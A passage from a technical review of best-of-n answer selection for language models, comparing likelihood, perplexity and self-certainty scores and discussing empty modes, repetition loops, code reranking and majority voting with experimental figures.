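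To look beyond the empty modes, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each length up to 12 tokens, using a translation model and a story model. When the length allowed a full sentence, these outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, so the empty output was only about five times as probable. However, 12 tokens leave little room for repetitive loops, so these results don't show that fixing the length would be enough to produce good long answers.

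Filtering empty examples out of the training data may not be enough either. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), points out that if some training examples break off early, even a perfect model can have a mode of one word and a stop token. No one appears to have published exact modes for a larger or more recent general model, so the rate of empty modes in current chat models is unknown.

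A related search has been useful on problems with one right answer. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) applied it to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about colored grids. They first collected every answer above a probability threshold. Because the most probable answer to a single version of a puzzle was not always correct, they rescored each answer on rotated, reflected and recolored versions and chose the one with the highest product of probabilities. This solved 71.6% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

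Wider searches have also failed to improve accuracy on reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that beam search performance stayed flat or got worse with wider beams on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beams of one to four reasoning paths on 5,975 questions, using perplexity to score the paths after every step. At a width of four, Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate as with a single sample, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.4 percentage points and Mistral-7B lost 3.9. All three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points, when a reward model trained to grade reasoning steps scored the paths instead.

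Because perplexity is already normalized for length, a simple preference for short text can't explain these losses. Dalal and colleagues blame noise, since the highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate. But if correct steps score even slightly higher on average and the noise is independent, picking the top score should do no worse than picking at random. A real loss would therefore suggest a bias toward wrong but predictable steps. The losses may not be real, however, since the standard error for Llama at width four was 3.4 points.

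### What carries over to best-of-n

Samples are rarely empty, even though the empty answer may be the most probable complete text. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence from six translation models. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one empty sample, and usually just one. LLaMA-7B typically gives the empty answer a probability of about 1 in 9,000, so a pool of 64 samples would contain one about 0.7% of the time. For Guanaco, the probability is about 1 in 400,000. Sampling at a low temperature should make empty answers rarer still, because it shifts probability toward the most likely next tokens, and the stop token is an unlikely first token.

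The same ranking applies when selecting from a pool of sampled answers. If the empty answer is the mode, it has the highest summed log-probability, so it is selected whenever it is in the pool. Answers that break off early or skip the reasoning have a similar advantage and can be much more common. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, random samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. A model can therefore generate answers of normal length and still score the short ones highest.

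None of this tests self-certainty. Later tokens can raise that score without limit, so exact search could never rule out a partial text.

Eikema and Aziz's samples also contained good translations. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with reference translations, a random sample scored 22.4 on average and beam search scored 28.6. The best of 30 samples, chosen by comparing them with the reference, scored 32.0. Choosing the sample most similar to the others, without using its likelihood, gave 28.8. This rule had some advantage because it also used METEOR to measure similarity. However, it does protect against degenerate output, since an empty translation resembles almost none of the other samples.

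## Human ratings and repetition in high-likelihood text

Exact search finds the most probable output, but a selector mostly chooses among far less probable texts. Human readers have to judge whether higher likelihood means better text in this range.

### The likelihood trap

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) compares human ratings of text with its likelihood under the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For a given opening, the researchers generated 100 continuations of equal length, from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers graded each one on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The ratings rose with log-probability over much of the range, then fell among the most probable texts. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

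Zhang and colleagues plot the curve without giving a number for the turning point, but their examples suggest roughly where it is. The table gives the log-probabilities of six continuations, three for each of two openings, with the labels they chose for illustration.

| Opening | Nonsense | Reasonable | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A football team's good start to the season | −177 | −74 | −14 |
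| A company's changes to its phone menu | −229 | −86 | −23 |

Both repetitive texts finish the current sentence and then copy the opening almost word for word. If the two openings are representative, the ratings peak at a log-likelihood between −74 and −23. If these texts have 30 tokens, like those in the rest of the study, the geometric mean probability per token is about 6% to 8% in the reasonable texts and 46% to 63% in the repetitive ones.

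Because the rated texts all had the same length, no length correction would help against this trap.

A larger experiment in the same paper, which compared sampling methods, supports the rising part of the curve. Workers who had passed a qualification test produced over 38,000 paired ratings of almost 10,000 texts. Unmodified sampling from the model got the worst ratings, so shifting toward more probable text helped at first. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages are more reliable than individual ratings, but each point on the trap curve averages only five texts.

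A pool of ordinary samples would rarely include text from the far end of this curve. The football text at −14 has a probability of about one in 1.2 million, so a pool of 64 unmodified samples would contain it about 0.005% of the time. Other copying texts, and sampling settings that favor probable tokens, make such a result more likely. Still, the ratings suggest that picking the more probable of two ordinary GPT-2 samples would usually have been an improvement.

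### Stories, summaries and translations

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) compared model output with human writing. Beam search with GPT-2 Large produced repetitive text that was much more predictable than what people write, while unmodified sampling produced text that was less probable than human text. As a compromise, the paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p.

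The size of the problem depends on the task. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) tested the same decoding methods on five tasks, scoring translation with BLEU and the other four with human ratings. More probable text was generally better in translation and summarization but generally worse in story writing. For most story prompts, the best story from beam search or greedy search (which always takes the most probable token) ranked below every story from the sampling methods.

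The table shows why, using stories from the medium-sized GPT-2. A story counts as looping if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| How the words were chosen | Looping stories | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 98.5% | 1.09 |
| Beam search, beam 5 | 90.7% | 1.11 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.85 | 5.7% | 6.33 |
| Top 30 tokens only | 0.5% | 7.38 |
| Unmodified sampling | 0.1% | 32.98 |
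| Human authors | 0% | 19.28 |

A selector that chose the lowest-perplexity text would pick a repetitive loop with a perplexity of 1.1 over any normal story in the pool, and it would rank the human stories close to last.

For every other task, loops made up less than 1% of the output. This fits the earlier calculation that likelihood is safer when a question has few acceptable answers, since a source text largely determines its translation, while a story prompt leaves almost everything open. But some of the contrast may come from the models, since GPT-2 wrote the stories and specialized systems produced the translations and summaries.

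### Safe replies

In dialogue, highly probable text is often bland without being repetitive. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* lists generic output among the known faults of language generators. It cites *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with systems that kept answering "I don't know".

"I don't know" fits nearly any question and, like the refusal in the earlier example, can be worded in few ways. If someone asks when the next train leaves, a model might give "I don't know" a probability of 1% and "At 6:40, from platform 2" a probability of 0.01%, so the first answer's likelihood is 100 times higher.

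One of Li and colleagues' remedies was to subtract from a reply's score part of the log-probability it has without the question. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.5% without the question and the train reply has 0.00001%, the question has only doubled the probability of the first but made the second 1,000 times as likely, so the train reply scores higher when the full amount is subtracted. A selector could apply the same correction by scoring each answer a second time without the prompt.

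Ratings of single replies can miss repetition across replies. In Wiher and colleagues' dialogue test, replies from greedy search averaged 4.66 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.91 for nucleus sampling and 3.33 for unmodified sampling. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is a reasonable remark in most conversations, but a problem when a chatbot says nothing else. A selector chooses one answer at a time, so it could do well in such a test and still make a system dull to use.

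### How a phrase turns into a loop

A loop starts when the model begins a sentence with words it has used before. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give the example "I love oranges. I love". The word "oranges" is now more likely than it was the first time, because it followed "I love" earlier in the context. If the model repeats it, the context contains two copies of the phrase, and a third becomes even more likely. After a few rounds, copying is the most probable continuation at nearly every position.

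To measure this rise, Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and fed it sequences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original. The average probability then climbed almost without interruption before leveling off. It rose faster and leveled off higher for sentences that were likely to begin with than for random strings. This helps explain why greedy search loops so readily, since it writes likely sentences.

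Human writers hardly ever do this. In the Wikipedia text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

The effect also appears in larger and newer models. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats greatly increased a sentence's probability in every model tested. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found the effect in freely generated text to be strong under greedy search and much weaker under random sampling, where an unlikely token can interrupt the pattern.

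The tendency to repeat may be quite local. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), the probability of a repeated word rose and leveled off at about 20 repetitions when measured directly after the repeats, but when measured one clause later, it peaked early and had fallen back by 30 repetitions. This drop appeared in all 13 models. So a model that writes one different clause may have a fair chance of leaving the loop.

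Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied attention and next-token predictions in two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. When predicting a token, these models gave most of their attention to the beginning of the text and the most recent stretch. Once repeated text filled that recent stretch, attention to it kept growing. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell to nearly zero and the top token's score jumped.

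That drop in entropy matters for certainty scores because a model in a loop is both very likely to write the next token and very certain about it. These experiments don't include human ratings of text across the range of self-certainty, but their measurements agree with the arithmetic. Switching from likelihood to average certainty therefore offers no obvious protection against repetition.

Lowest group confidence might do better. Duan and colleagues found that loops of whole sentences often follow a passage full of words such as "But" and "Wait", where the model is uncertain and keeps retrying. The window with the lowest confidence could capture that passage if the passage is long enough to lower an average over 2,048 tokens.

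### Whether continuing a loop is a mistake

Many researchers blame repetition on training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that the standard objective causes it, and they add a term that lowers the probability of tokens the text has already used. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, examine a different weakness of training. A model learns to continue human text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes.

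One can also argue that a model in a loop is predicting correctly. Song lyrics, log files and spam repeat themselves, and a text that has already repeated a sentence several times is probably one of these. Suppose one document in 10,000 is of this kind, and each sentence in it repeats the previous one with a probability of 99%. In all other documents, the probability is 0.02%, as in the Wikipedia text. An ideal predictor would then assign a probability of about 33% to another repeat after seeing one, and about 99% after seeing two. These predictions are correct, but text generated from them would be useless as an essay.

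In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that supports this account of why loops persist. They trained small models to find paths through a graph, where a model could either advance or return to the start. When just one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability of returning rose toward 1 as a loop went on, but without those examples it stayed roughly constant.

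This doesn't explain why a loop begins in otherwise normal text. The evidence points to training. Pipis and colleagues compared OpenThinker3-1.5B with QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on. On AIME problems at temperature 0 (greedy search), the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher.

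They say this happens because making progress is often harder to learn than going back. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Returning is then the most probable action, so greedy search returns every time. In a second version of the task, the model gave slightly higher probability to some of several equally good options, and it tended to favor the same ones at each visit. Greedy search then kept trying the same wrong paths and solved 44% of the tasks, while sampling at the higher temperatures they tested solved about 99%.

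Training can weaken this tendency. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificial repetitive texts to lower the probability of each successive copy, which reduced looping without raising perplexity on ordinary text. The original predictions may still have been correct, because ordinary text contains so few loops that a model could become worse at predicting them without visibly affecting its perplexity.

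The dispute matters less for selection than it might seem. Better training can make loops rarer by preventing them from starting. But if continuing a loop is a good prediction, even an excellent model will give the loops it does produce very high likelihood and certainty, and a selector using either score will still choose them.

### How often a selector meets a loop today

Looping rates depend heavily on temperature. Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, they found loops in 76% of AIME answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and in 37% from the 32-billion-parameter version. At higher temperatures, looping largely disappeared. Best-of-n needs varied samples and so rarely uses temperature 0, which makes these rates a poor guide to how often its candidates will loop.

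Duan and colleagues tested open models at a temperature of 0.6, a more realistic setting, and applied a mild penalty on repeated tokens. Looping rates without the penalty may be higher. On AIME 2025, the share of answers that looped ranged from 0% to 10% across 12 reasoning models. The test has only 30 problems, so a single looping answer accounts for 3.3% of a model's answers. The 200 questions they used from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, give a somewhat better estimate.

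Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured how often models loop when they have no real question to answer. They gave 16 open models short neutral openings such as "Actually," with none of the usual chat formatting. The models wrote up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. Of the outputs, 6.8% degenerated, meaning that a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text.

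The table's last column gives the chance that a pool of 64 samples contains at least one loop, assuming every answer is equally likely to loop.

| Models and task | Temperature | Looping answers | Pools of 64 with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models, SuperGPQA | 0.6 | 0% to 7.5%, median 2.5% | 80% at the median |
| 5 open instruction-tuned models, SuperGPQA | 0.6 | 0% to 0.5% | Up to 27% |
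| DeepSeek models, no question | 1.0 | 1.9% | 71% |
| All 16 open models, no question | 1.0 | 6.8% | 99% |
| Qwen models, no question | 1.0 | 10.3% | Over 99% |

The rates without a question are probably higher than they would be in normal use. With the usual chat formatting, the same openings often led to a short reply asking what the user wanted. Many of the loops repeated polite closing phrases such as "let me know", which appeared in about 28% of Qwen's degenerate outputs.

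Loops also cluster on hard questions, which lowers the share of pools that contain one. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. If loops averaged 2.5% of all answers but came entirely from one question in ten, only 10% of pools would contain a loop. But each of those pools would contain about 16 loops, and they would be the pools for hard questions, where a good selector can help most.

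Models loop much more often on some tasks. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 such tasks, called LoopBench, which includes computing square roots to hundreds of digits and solving large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of these tasks, and the API models on 5% to 23%. Most of the API models, all from 2025 and including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, never looped on AIME or SuperGPQA, though finding no loops on 200 questions is still compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. People who run these selectors mostly use open-weight models, because the newest commercial ones provide so few probabilities.

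Discarding every answer that hits the token limit would remove most loops before any scoring. In Kwon and Zou's data, more than 96% of degenerate passages ran to that limit, so the filter would reduce a degeneration rate of 6.8% to less than 0.3%, and the share of pools with a loop from 99% to about 16%. It would also discard good answers that are just long, and miss answers that repeat the same reasoning in different words before stopping. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that several times made the same mistake on a divisibility problem, reached the same contradiction and started over.

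Software can also interrupt loops during sampling. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) lowers a token's score if the token would extend a passage copied from earlier in the text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it cut the share of steps at which a model extended a copied passage of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. These figures don't show how many answers looped, because they count steps and include legitimate repetition, and many of the prompts were designed to cause loops. The method also roughly halved the rate in two larger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. In a blind comparison, raters judged its output better at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the unmodified output better in 7%, with the rest tied.

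This method can conflict with a likelihood selector. To leave a loop, the model has to write a token to which it originally gave a low probability. If the selector uses the original probabilities, that token lowers the answer's score, and any answer with a loop that the sampler failed to stop will still score higher.

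## Best-of-n experiments that compare the scores

A selection experiment tests the scores directly by using each one to choose from the same pool of answers and counting how often the chosen answer is correct. In some of the first such experiments with large language models, the answers were computer programs, because software can check a program by running it.

### Likelihood as a way to rank code

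*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests. It also compared ways to choose one sample without running tests, because autocomplete tools usually have no tests to run and should show the user only one suggestion. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by summed log-probability could be slightly worse than random.

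Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability out of 100 raised this to 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems, so this method achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, tested a later Codex model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, whether they chose programs by summed or mean log-probability. As the arithmetic of the two scores predicts, the sum favored short programs, many of which did nothing except return, and the mean favored long ones, many of them full of repeated code.

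To check the cause, they added three useless programs to each problem's pool: a bare return statement, a list of print statements for the numbers 1 to 50, and a comment that copied the instructions. The summed score tended to rank the bare return near the top, and the mean tended to rank the print statements there. Codex hadn't written these programs, so the test doesn't show how often such programs appear in real pools, but the falling accuracy suggests that they are common enough to affect the results.

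Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested a "reviewer" score, which is the probability the model gives to the instructions after reading the program. On its own, this score favored the copied instructions. They therefore added the two log-probabilities, so that a program has to be likely given the instructions and also make the instructions easy to guess, which a bare return does not. This raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points over using the program's likelihood alone. The combined score is closely related to the correction for "I don't know" replies in dialogue.

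Simple filters helped too, including with the plain likelihood scores. One removed programs that were empty or contained only a trivial statement. Another removed any program that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of its size, since repetitive text compresses well. (The second filter needs no knowledge of programming, so it might work on prose.)

Ranking by likelihood is still used. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists it as one of four main approaches to choosing among code samples, along with comparing the code's meaning with the request, running the code, and asking a language model to judge it.

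### Self-certainty against perplexity

Kang and colleagues compared likelihood and certainty scores on the same samples. They drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and used each score to choose an answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The first test was LiveBench-Math, which was released after the model, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

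With 16 or more samples, the certainty scores generally beat perplexity, but only self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples. Perplexity, entropy, the exponential of entropy and the sum of squared probabilities all leveled off or got worse after 16.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MATH contains competition problems, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of short Python programs. Each dataset has one row for a pool of 8 samples and one for a large pool. Greedy search produces only one answer, so its result is the same in both rows.

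| Dataset and pool size | Greedy search | First sample with an answer | Lowest perplexity | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, 8 | 12.23 | 17.66 | 20.44 | 20.87 | 22.50 |
| LiveBench-Math, 32 | 12.23 | 17.66 | 18.32 | 22.01 | 26.25 |
| GSM8K, 8 | 84.00 | 82.08 | 87.01 | 87.32 | 89.42 |
| GSM8K, 64 | 84.00 | 82.08 | 87.81 | 88.90 | 90.99 |
| MATH, 8 | 47.96 | 49.08 | 53.34 | 54.63 | 58.60 |
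| MATH, 64 | 47.96 | 49.09 | 51.96 | 56.70 | 63.40 |
| CRUXEval-O, 8 | 39.88 | 42.93 | 44.67 | 45.38 | 47.58 |
| CRUXEval-O, 64 | 39.88 | 42.93 | 45.10 | 45.83 | 50.42 |

With 8 samples, selecting by self-certainty beat selecting by perplexity by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. With the large pools, it won by 4.7 points on MATH and 3.7 on LiveBench-Math, because self-certainty did better as the pool grew while selecting by perplexity did worse. On the other two datasets, perplexity improved slightly. The evidence for self-certainty therefore comes mainly from large pools of answers to hard math problems.

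Majority voting beat both scores on every dataset, and on MATH it did better with 8 samples than self-certainty did with 64. So for questions with a short final answer, majority voting works much better than self-certainty alone.

Self-certainty's lead over greedy search also appears inflated. Before comparing the scores, Kang and colleagues removed every response from which their software couldn't extract an answer, while greedy search produced only one response. On LiveBench-Math, taking the first sample with an extractable answer, without using any score, beat greedy search by 5.4 points. That is more than half of self-certainty's 9.8-point lead with 32 samples.

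Reward models gave mixed results. On GSM8K with 64 samples, a 7-billion-parameter model that grades each reasoning step reached 95.15%, far above self-certainty, and a 3-billion-parameter model that grades whole answers reached 89.91%. But on CRUXEval-O, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 42.00% with 8 samples to 39.62% with 64, and both scores were below that of the first usable sample. Self-certainty doesn't have this weakness on CRUXEval-O, which supports the argument that reward models can be unreliable outside their training data.

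Self-certainty also helped a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the Level 3 problems in MATH, although extra samples added little. Selecting by self-certainty gave an accuracy of 83.29% with 4 samples and 84.08% with 64, compared with about 81.4% for the first usable sample. Majority voting improved from 83.64% to 87.62% with the same numbers of samples. The experiment was run only once.

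The fifth dataset, LiveCodeBench, requires whole programs as answers, which rules out voting. With Llama, a random sample was correct 18.14% of the time, greedy search 19.12%, and the most self-certain of 64 samples 21.90%. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the figures were 52.12% for both baselines and 55.43% for self-certainty. Asking Qwen to choose the most consistent of 8 programs gave 54.48%, about the same as self-certainty with 8 samples (54.74%). Kang and colleagues didn't report perplexity on this test, so it's unclear whether self-certainty avoids the trivial and repetitive programs that selection by likelihood tends to favor.

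### Is the even weighting necessary?

Self-certainty gives tokens the model will almost never write the same weight as plausible ones, as the four-token example showed. In one experiment that bears on whether this helps, Kang and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution in the formula with the frequencies of tokens in the model's own solutions to MATH training problems. With 64 samples, accuracy on MATH was 56.78% with the new version and 56.46% with the original, so the even weighting made no real difference there. On GSM8K, accuracy was 86.35% with the new version and 88.55% with the original. These results also come from single runs.

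They also offer a theoretical reason for the score. A training step that makes one token more probable raises self-certainty at that position if the token's probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.46, so reinforcing the first token raises self-certainty and reinforcing the second lowers it. The most probable token nearly always meets this condition, so training that reinforces what a model already tends to write will also make it more self-certain.

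I find this a weak argument for using the score to select answers, since it applies equally to stock phrases and common mistakes.

### Responses without an answer

Kang and colleagues looked separately at responses without an extractable answer on the Level 4 problems in MATH. These responses ranked as more confident than the others by perplexity but had low self-certainty scores. The paper attributes the missing answers to repetition and early stopping, and the preprint also cites reasoning that ran too long without following the instructions.

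The experiment doesn't separate loops from other failures, so it doesn't show that loops get low self-certainty. If they did, the earlier calculation would be badly wrong, because a model in a loop gives each next token a probability near 1. The prompts asked for the reasoning and the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and according to the preprint, most of the unusable responses broke the format instructions. A sound solution in plain prose could therefore count as a no-answer response. If loops were a small share of these responses, they could all have had very high scores without raising the average much.

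Question difficulty may also explain part of the result. The comparison pools responses to different questions, and average self-certainty falls as problems get harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. Hard questions probably produce more no-answer responses, which would then score low even if their self-certainty were no different from that of other responses to the same question. Looking at a single difficulty level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The perplexity result is more convincing because the no-answer responses scored higher, even though hard questions should make a model less confident.

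The software removed these responses before selection, which protected every selector from a good deal of degenerate text. The no-answer rate was below 2% on the easiest MATH problems, but even a 2% rate, spread evenly, would put at least one such response in 73% of pools of 64. Since perplexity favored these responses, removing them probably helped perplexity more than it helped self-certainty, and the true gap between the two could be larger than the one in the table. Because these responses were removed, something else must have made perplexity a worse selector in large pools on LiveBench-Math. The cause may be loops that begin after the model has stated its answer, which the filter doesn't catch.

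### Why averaging the scores for each answer fails

On MATH, Kang and colleagues grouped samples by final answer, averaged the self-certainty scores in each group, and chose the answer with the highest average. This method's accuracy was 46.92% with 8 samples and 32.94% with 64, compared with 49.09% from taking the first usable sample.

One of their examples shows how this happens. A shop sells glasses for $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that, and the question is what 16 glasses cost. Three of six samples gave $50, and two gave the correct answer, $64. The sixth gave $12.50 because it compounded the discount, making each glass cost 60% of the one before. Its self-certainty was 17.13, the highest of the six. The two correct samples had 16.94 and 16.36, an average of 16.65. So $12.50 has the highest average, even though only one sample gave that answer.

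An average over many samples stays close to its expected value, but an average over one sample can be far from it. Suppose the samples with the correct answer average 17.0, and each wrong answer occurs just once, with a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 16.5 and standard deviation 0.7. Each wrong answer then has a 24% chance of scoring above 17.0. A larger pool contains more of these one-off answers, so the chance that at least one scores above 17.0 rises, from 42% with two wrong answers to 98% with 15.

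Choosing the single most self-certain sample is less vulnerable than averaging, because a common answer also gets many chances at a high score. In the same example, with 40 correct samples and the same spread, the highest-scoring correct sample would typically score about 18.5, and the highest-scoring of 15 wrong samples about 17.7. The steep fall from 46.92% to 32.94% therefore comes mainly from the averaging and is weak evidence about self-certainty itself.

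Adding the scores for each answer gave 63.51% with 64 samples, almost the same as the 63.40% from majority voting, because the scores are so similar that adding them is nearly the same as counting votes. The rank-based vote did slightly better, with 64.10% for the best exponent. In the example of the glasses, an exponent of 1 gives the correct answer, $64, nine votes and each wrong answer six.

The choice of score matters less when the score only adjusts a vote. On the hardest MATH problems, plain voting reached 37.99% accuracy. Rank-based voting, using the better of two exponents for each score, reached 39.43% with self-certainty, 39.35% with the sum of squared probabilities, 39.12% with entropy and 38.60% with perplexity. These results also come from a single run.

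### Windowed scores and filtered votes

Fu and colleagues tested confidence scores on much longer answers and larger pools. They generated 4,096 solutions to each problem, repeatedly drew 512 of them at random, and took a vote among each draw. Weighting each vote by the solution's average top-k confidence made almost no difference. The result stayed within 0.4 points of an ordinary majority vote in all 14 combinations of model and test.

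They argue that averaging over a long solution hides local problems, which often show up as a cluster of low-confidence words such as "wait", "however" and "think again". The windowed scores are meant to expose these passages. Tail confidence, which covers only the end of a solution, also rests on the idea that long reasoning often gets worse as it goes on and that the final steps decide the answer.

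The largest improvements came from discarding the 90% of solutions with the lowest scores and taking a vote among the remaining 51 or so. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote, then of this filtered vote using tail confidence. BRUMO is another math competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA's science questions.

| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
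| AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 93.3 | 85.3 → 89.4 | 96.7 → 97.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 97.0 → 99.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 86.7 → 89.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 92.9 → 88.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.5 → 74.0 | 72.2 → 72.5 | – |

Bottom-10% group confidence was less reliable. It raised accuracy by as much as 9.9 points but lowered it in 5 of the 14 cases, by up to 3.8 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model is confident but wrong. They suggest keeping 90% of the solutions as a safer option, though this usually changes the result very little.

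AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so the 4.0-point loss on HMMT is little more than one problem and the 14.3-point gain is about four. Averaging over 64 random draws reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

These results also don't isolate the benefit of windows. The main comparison uses average confidence only to weight votes, but uses windowed scores both to weight votes and to discard solutions. Some of the improvement may come from discarding solutions, which might also have worked with average confidence. Because about 51 solutions still vote, the results don't measure how often the highest-scoring solution is correct, which is what matters in best-of-n.

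### Judging the whole response

All the experiments so far count a response as good if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, looked at the quality of the reasoning too. They sampled 16 responses per problem from nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six tests of math, science and common sense. GPT-4o-mini then graded the most confident response and a randomly chosen one for consistency, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. (Human graders were within one point of its scores, on a five-point scale, 78% of the time.)

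Choosing a response by confidence rather than at random improved the reasoning for four models and made it worse for five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change ranged from a gain of 0.076 for the smallest DeepSeek model to a loss of 0.134 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Averaged over the nine models, choosing by confidence was slightly worse. A model's overall accuracy didn't predict whether selection would help.

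Phi-4-Reasoning's loss came at least partly from repetition loops. Several of its most confident responses solved the problem in a few lines and then repeated a phrase such as "I'll produce final answer" for thousands of characters. Asked to divide a 249-page book over three days of reading, the model correctly answered 83 pages a day and then repeated itself for about 8,600 characters.

Among the tenth of Phi-4-Reasoning's responses with the highest confidence, 79.3% were correct, the highest share of any of the nine models. But the reasoning in that tenth scored 69.7 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most confident half. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a success despite the lower reasoning score. Filtering out responses without an answer wouldn't have helped, because the responses that loop still give an answer.

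The confidence score in this experiment is a likelihood score, the average probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens. A long loop inflates this score, even though it seems designed to resist dilution by easy tokens. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which the 20 least probable average 0.30 and the rest average 0.95. Its score is 0.30. If the model then loops for another 1,800 nearly certain tokens, the lowest tenth grows to 200 tokens, roughly the entire original solution, and the score rises to about 0.89.

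Bottom-10% group confidence has the same weakness, since a loop adds windows and the lowest tenth then includes more of them. Tail confidence could do even worse, because after 2,048 tokens of looping it measures only the loop. Lowest group confidence is safer here because adding windows cannot raise the minimum. No one appears to have tested these predictions by selecting from pools with known loops.

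### Open-ended writing

There is very little evidence on essays, stories, advice and other writing that has no correct answer. Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty generalizes to open-ended tasks, but their only such task is writing code that must pass tests. Pathak and colleagues judged answers on more than correctness, but their questions still had known answers. *Beyond Logits*, a 2026 conference paper that proposes selecting answers by changes in a model's internal activations, reports that confidence-based methods can fail when confidence is misleading, but it also used reasoning benchmarks.

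Results on math may not carry over to prose. A math problem restricts what a good response can contain, so low confidence may well signal a mistake. A surprising turn in a story also lowers the model's confidence, but it may be the best part. The older ratings of GPT-2's writing give some reason for this concern, but GPT-2 is a much weaker model and the ratings don't cover self-certainty.

A proper test would have people compare essays chosen from the same pool by self-certainty, by perplexity and at random. The pool would have to include drafts that loop or are unfinished, because software couldn't filter them out by checking for a final answer, which essays don't have.

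## Statistical tests of whether certainty measures length

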